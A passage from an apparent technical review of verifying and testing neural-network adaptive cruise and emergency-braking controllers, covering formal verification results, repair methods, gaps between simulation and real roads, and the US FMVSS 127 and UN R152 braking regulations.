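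They also compared N³V with four closed-loop tools on 0.009 per cent of the states. Of the four, only NNV reached a result, proving in 711 seconds that the car would be safe for 0.1 seconds. N³V needed 124 seconds to check all the states for a trip of any length. Much of this advantage comes from the proof about the physics, which the other tools could not use.

That physics is very simple, and the car ahead never brakes, so the certificate doesn't cover the emergencies that adversarial training is meant to prepare for. If the distances are in metres, the maximum braking strength of 100 is ten times what Wang and colleagues assume and far beyond what a road car can do.

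### A lead car that brakes

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, extended the method to a lead vehicle that can brake at any time. Their model also allows the follower's reaction time to vary up to T, and its brakes to be weaker than the leader's. If the follower can rely on a deceleration of at least b_f and the leader can brake at up to b_l, the follower may hold a constant speed only if the gap is longer than

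v_f²/(2·b_f) − v_l²/(2·b_l) + v_f·T

If both cars brake equally well, this is the safe distance of Wang and colleagues with T as the reaction delay.

Prebet and colleagues applied the rule to networks that choose whether to brake, hold speed or accelerate in highway-env, a highway traffic simulator. They trained one network in the simulator's default traffic, where the other cars follow the intelligent driver model and rarely brake hard. This network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs behind a lead vehicle that made an emergency stop.

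For another network, the training was changed so that a car began an emergency stop with a probability of 15 per cent at each decision, and 80 per cent of the runs started from safe states. The network was also reduced to two layers of 16 units to make verification easier. It had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking lead vehicle. The test was somewhat easier because the follower could now brake as hard as the leader, but the change from 996 crashes to none still suggests that scripted emergencies can remove many failures without an adversary.

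Verification gave a much less favourable result.

| Result | Trained in default traffic | Trained with frequent emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking lead vehicle | 996 | 0 |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time to find all regions (hours) | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Crashes starting from the regions, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes starting from the regions, braking lead vehicle | 3,593 | 8,713 |

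### Why an unsafe region need not show up as a crash

A counterexample region is a piece of the input space where the network follows a single linear formula and chooses a forbidden action in at least one safe state. The number of these regions does not measure how much of the input space is unsafe, because the network may act correctly in the rest of a region, and a larger network can divide the same unsafe area into more regions. The two counts in the table are also hard to compare because the check of the smaller network covered traffic with up to five cars, while the check of the larger one covered only two.

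A forbidden action does not always lead to a crash either. It leaves the follower too close to stop if the leader brakes as hard as possible, but the leader may not brake that hard. This is why simulations from the same regions produced many more crashes when the leader braked.

Most importantly, a simulation may never reach the region where the controller fails. Prebet and colleagues chose the starting positions for their 1,000 runs at random and thinned out the traffic so that enough of them were safe. This probably produced few starts close to the limit of the safe distance, where braking late matters most. The verifier examines those states whether or not normal driving leads to them. When Prebet and colleagues started simulations from the regions the verifier returned, the network that had no crashes in testing crashed thousands of times.

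A few of those crashes were simulator errors. In 181 cases in default traffic and 40 behind a braking lead vehicle, the follower crashed even under full braking, which the proof rules out. The simulator's time step caused these crashes. If a simulator updates a car's position ten times a second using its speed at the start of each step, a car braking at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s stops after 41 metres instead of the correct 40. With shorter steps, these false crashes disappeared, but almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained.

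Neither Teuber and colleagues nor Prebet and colleagues ran a falsification search on their cars, so their results show only that verification finds failures that ordinary simulation misses. A falsification tool that can choose the starting gap and speeds, like the one in FRARL, might have found many of the same crashes. But it could not have shown that it had found them all, or that the retrained cruise controller was safe in the states Teuber and colleagues certified.

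The proved rule is useful even if the network fails the check. A runtime monitor can test each action before the car carries it out and replace a forbidden one with braking. Prebet and colleagues added such a monitor to the network that had crashed 996 times, and it then completed 1,000 runs without a crash. Its average reward rose from 5.44 to 16.47. A related program called a shield, which picks the permitted action that the network ranks highest, did equally well behind a braking lead vehicle.

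### Repairing a controller without a proof

*AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) also retrains a controller on its failures, but corrects the controller's actions first. The program runs the controller in 10,000 random scenarios and finds the stretches where it breaks a safety rule. For each stretch, a genetic algorithm searches for a small change to the preceding accelerations that would have kept the run safe, typically by having the follower brake earlier. The controller then learns to imitate the corrected runs.

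Lyu and colleagues' cruise-control rule requires the follower to stay at least its braking distance plus 10 metres behind the lead vehicle and not to exceed a set speed, so a controller can break the rule without crashing. Each search returns several possible corrections, and the researchers compared three ways of choosing among them. The table shows the share of 1,000 new test runs that satisfied the rule.

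| Controller | Before repair | Correction that barely satisfies the rule | Correction closest to the original actions | Random correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 10 units | 97.4% | 76.0% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| 3 layers of 30 units | 84.1% | 96.7% | 81.9% | 72.3% |

The best of the three choices for the larger controller cut its violations from 15.9 to 3.3 per cent, but increased the smaller controller's from 2.6 to 24 per cent. The best repair of the smaller controller reduced its violations by only five runs in 1,000. Four of the six repairs made the controller worse. Lyu and colleagues suggest that poor retraining may be the cause. The corrected runs are safe, but the retrained network only approximates them, and the method does not guarantee that the network will be safe when it drives by itself. The three choices ranked in the same order on the retraining data, so an engineer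 could at least have rejected the harmful repairs before using them.

The method is also slow. Correcting one run took 6.6 minutes on average for the smaller controller and 9.3 minutes for the larger one. For all 1,800 unsafe runs of the larger controller, that adds up to about 280 hours of computing.

### Network size and cost

The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified, for collision avoidance between aircraft, have 270 ReLU units. In the worst case, the running time of their method grows in proportion to

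2^(M + N + 2^I)

where M is the number of elementary conditions in the safety rule, N is the number of ReLU units and I is the number of inputs. Each additional unit can double the time. Going from two inputs to five raises the last term from 4 to 32, which multiplies the worst case by about 270 million. Actual running times are usually far below this, because most combinations of active units never occur. The check of the highway network with 32 units and inputs for up to five cars finished in 1.9 hours, and proving a network safe is often quicker than listing all its failures.

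Closed-loop methods face a similar limit. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that the best current tools still cannot handle the network sizes and nonlinear physics of autonomous systems. Some methods are fast but give loose bounds, while others are precise but too slow for large networks. Akinwande and colleagues start with loose bounds, split the problem wherever those bounds are inconclusive, and run many of the parts in parallel on graphics processors. They report a significant improvement over earlier tools.

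The policies of Wang and colleagues are small enough that verification is plausible. They have two hidden layers of 64 units, like the smaller cruise controller of Teuber and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also treat cars as point masses, which fits the model of Prebet and colleagues well. N³V supports only ReLU units, so a policy with any other type would need retraining or a different tool. The safety rule would also have to cover reversing, which the highway model excludes by assuming that a braking car stops at zero speed.

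## How close are the test scenarios to braking on a real road?

A simulated violation rate, like a safety proof, holds only for the model of the car and road used to calculate it. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, the following car slows in the same time step as the policy's command. A real car first has to build up brake pressure, and it also relies on imperfect sensors and may be driving on a wet road. Wang and colleagues and the Surrey group measured their policies' failure rates only in simulation.

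### What a fifth of a second costs

At 30 m/s, an extra delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes act adds 30 × 0.2 = 6 metres to the stopping distance. Wang and colleagues' safe distance for two cars at that speed is 9 metres, which covers only the 0.3-second reaction delay they assume. With the extra 0.2 seconds, the total delay is 0.5 seconds and the safe distance is 15 metres. If a follower with this longer delay is only 9 metres behind when the leader brakes fully, it hits the leader about two seconds later, travelling 5 m/s (18 km/h) faster than the leader.

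The effect of a brake delay on the violation rate depends on how much of the 0.3 seconds the policy already uses. If it brakes as soon as the leader does, it can still stop in time with a delay of 0.2 seconds. But the BA reward does not discourage late braking as long as the car avoids a crash, and a policy that has learned to brake late has less time left to make up for the delay.

The effect of a delay also depends on how the lead vehicle drives. About 15 per cent of the simulator's random starts are within 6 metres of the safe distance, but few recorded drivers brake hard enough for a difference of 6 metres to decide whether the vehicles collide. A delay might therefore raise the collision rate only slightly behind recorded drivers but much more behind an adversary. Researchers could measure this without a real car by rerunning the tests on the finished policies with every command delayed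 by five time steps (0.2 seconds).

Brake timing also varies in production cars. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes tests cited by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group of car makers. In these tests of three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, the time left before a collision when the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 30 m/s, a 0.15-second variation would amount to 4.5 metres, half of the 9-metre safe distance.

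Reversing, the other violation that Wang and colleagues count, would largely disappear on a real car, because it comes from the point-mass model.

### Wet roads, sensors and other road users

Wang and colleagues assume that both cars can always brake at 10 m/s². If a wet road limited both to 5 m/s², two cars at 30 m/s would still need only 9 metres between them, because the leader would also take longer to stop. But a follower at 30 m/s behind a leader at 20 m/s would need 59 metres instead of 34. Wet roads would therefore add collisions mainly where the follower is closing fast. The Surrey group's simulator does include slippery roads.

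Sensor errors can cause both late braking and needless braking, but a violation rate reflects only late braking. The lead vehicle's acceleration, one of the policy's five inputs, is especially hard to measure. A car could estimate it from successive readings of the lead vehicle's speed. If two readings 0.04 seconds apart are wrong by 0.1 m/s in opposite directions, the estimate is wrong by 5 m/s², which is as large as the deceleration in firm braking. Averaging over more readings reduces the error but adds delay.

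Cut-ins would add some collisions that the controller could have prevented and some that it could not. If a car travelling at 25 m/s merges 10 metres ahead of a follower at 30 m/s, the gap is less than half the safe distance of 23 metres. The follower can easily avoid a crash if the other car holds its speed, but cannot avoid one if that car immediately brakes fully. A test with cut-ins therefore needs a rule for separating the two kinds of collision. The single-lane simulator needs no such rule because no car can cut in.

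The task does not include pedestrians. The policy's inputs describe one vehicle straight ahead, with no sideways position, so the policy could not distinguish a person stepping into the road from one standing on the pavement.

Wang and colleagues' simulator also has no car behind the ego vehicle. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes from 30 m/s at 10 m/s² with another car following 45 metres behind at the same speed. If that car's driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², the car needs about 109 metres to stop and has only 90. This crash would not appear in the published violation rates, even if the ego vehicle had no reason to brake.

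### The American test track

Official tests put a complete car, including its sensors and brakes, on a track. The US rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which applies to cars and light trucks of up to 4,536 kilograms. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), describes three kinds of test with a lead vehicle.

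| Lead vehicle | Tested car's speed, driver does not brake | Tested car's speed, driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Starts at the tested car's speed, 12–40 m ahead, and brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

In the tests with driver braking, the brake pedal is pressed about one second after the collision warning, far enough to produce 0.4 g of deceleration on its own. The car passes if it warns the driver and then brakes without touching the lead vehicle. It doesn't have to give a warning if adaptive cruise control is on. The system must also work at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, although the lead-vehicle tests only go up to 100 km/h.

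Testers run the lead-vehicle tests in favourable conditions, with daylight, clean sensors, no rain or fog, and a straight, dry, nearly level surface. The surface has a peak friction coefficient of 1.02, which corresponds to a deceleration of about 10 m/s², the value Wang and colleagues use. Separate tests, some in the dark, use adult and child mannequins that cross the road, stand in it or walk along it.

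The emergencies in official tests are milder than the worst case in the simulator. If two cars are travelling at 80 km/h, 12 metres apart, and the leader brakes at 0.5 g, the follower can wait about 1.6 seconds before braking at 10 m/s² and still avoid contact. If the leader also brakes at 10 m/s², as Wang and colleagues' simulation allows, the follower has only 0.54 seconds. Much of the difficulty on the track lies in detecting the lead vehicle and operating real brakes, which the simulation leaves out.

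Training on recorded traffic may not cover even the simplest official test, an approach to a stationary car. The test begins five seconds before the collision would occur, or 111 metres from the car at 80 km/h. For the same speeds, the simulator would start with a gap of 31 to 71 metres, and stationary vehicles are rare in highD. Neither of the two published test sets isolates this case, so it is unclear which policies would pass.

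### One touch is a failure

Car makers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, or to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs. NHTSA refused both requests in November 2024. If a car has a 5 per cent chance of failing each run, independently of the others, it has a 99.6 per cent chance of succeeding in at least five of seven runs but only a 70 per cent chance of succeeding in all seven.

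Production cars were improving at the time. NHTSA cited tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, in which the share of cars that avoided a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h in every run rose from 10 per cent for the 2023 model year to 56 per cent for 2024. The Alliance pointed out that in NHTSA's own research on 2023 models, only one car avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario, and even that car failed at least one run of the hardest test. NHTSA replied that the car had not been designed for the new rule and cost less than the market average, which suggested that other cars could meet the standard by 2029.

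Two years later, NHTSA was less confident. On 24 November 2026 it proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The agency cited preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which systems performed poorly at high speeds and in low light. Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes the agency's concern that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore to sell, some vehicles.

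FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* gives new deadlines of 2031 for large manufacturers and 2032 for small ones. The extension is only a proposal, despite the headline, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule. The Alliance has also challenged the standard in a federal appeals court. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the court put the case on hold in February 2025, and it was still pending when NHTSA announced its proposal.

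### The UN rule

Many other countries use vehicle rules agreed through the United Nations. Under the UN agreement, a national authority approves a vehicle type and other participating countries recognise the approval, whereas manufacturers certify their own vehicles under the American system. *UN Regulation No. 152*, from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers emergency braking in passenger cars and vans and entered into force on 22 January 2020.

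GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* lists two changes that took effect on 30 September 2021. One revised how false reactions are assessed and added provisions for switching the system off automatically. The other, the 02 series of amendments, added a test with a bicycle. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024), the Spanish version in the EU's Official Journal, includes a further supplement that took effect on 24 September 2023.

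The UN regulation has legal force in the EU through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), which sets safety requirements for approving new vehicle types and lists the UN rules that apply. The European Commission has drafted an update of that list to reflect the 02 series. Australia is considering the same series, and the Australian Department of Infrastructure's consultation draft, *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), reproduces it in an appendix.

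### Braking for nothing

A car that brakes at every opportunity would do well in tests that count only collisions. FMVSS 127 therefore includes two tests in which the car should not brake. In one, it drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind used to cover holes during roadworks. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two vehicles parked 4.5 metres apart. In both tests, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g, or about 2.5 m/s², to the driver's own braking.

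Much depends on the sensors. A radar may register the plate as an obstacle, and if the sensors report a stationary vehicle ahead, even a perfect policy will brake. But a BA policy could also fail with perfect sensors. It always had a lead vehicle in training, so its response to an empty lane is unpredictable. Engineers would have to enter a value for the missing vehicle, such as a very large gap, and the policy might respond by braking, since the BA reward did not discourage it.

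The ACC reward does not rule out short, hard braking either. A follower that is outside the safe distance and 2 m/s faster than the leader can brake at 5 m/s² for 0.4 seconds without losing any reward. That is twice the deceleration at which a car fails the American test. A reward for a real car would need a term that penalizes unnecessary braking, and the simulation would need runs with an empty lane and with objects beside the road.

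A BA policy would also need a rule for taking over from the driver, who in the official procedures holds the speed steady until the warning sounds. Taking over early leaves more room to stop but causes more needless braking. John Bozzella, the Alliance's president, has argued that FMVSS 127 gets this balance wrong. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, quotes his warning that without substantial changes the standard will make cars drive unpredictably and erratically. He is not neutral, because the Alliance is suing to block the rule.

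False braking also happens on the road. NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023 after 18 complaints of automatic braking without an obstacle. Land Line reports that some trucks came to a complete stop in their lane. Truck drivers have also described systems that reacted to the shadow of an overpass or to a guardrail on a bend. The two American tests for cars include neither situation. The UN rule may also change. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* lists a French paper from September 2025 on false activation and driver intervention.
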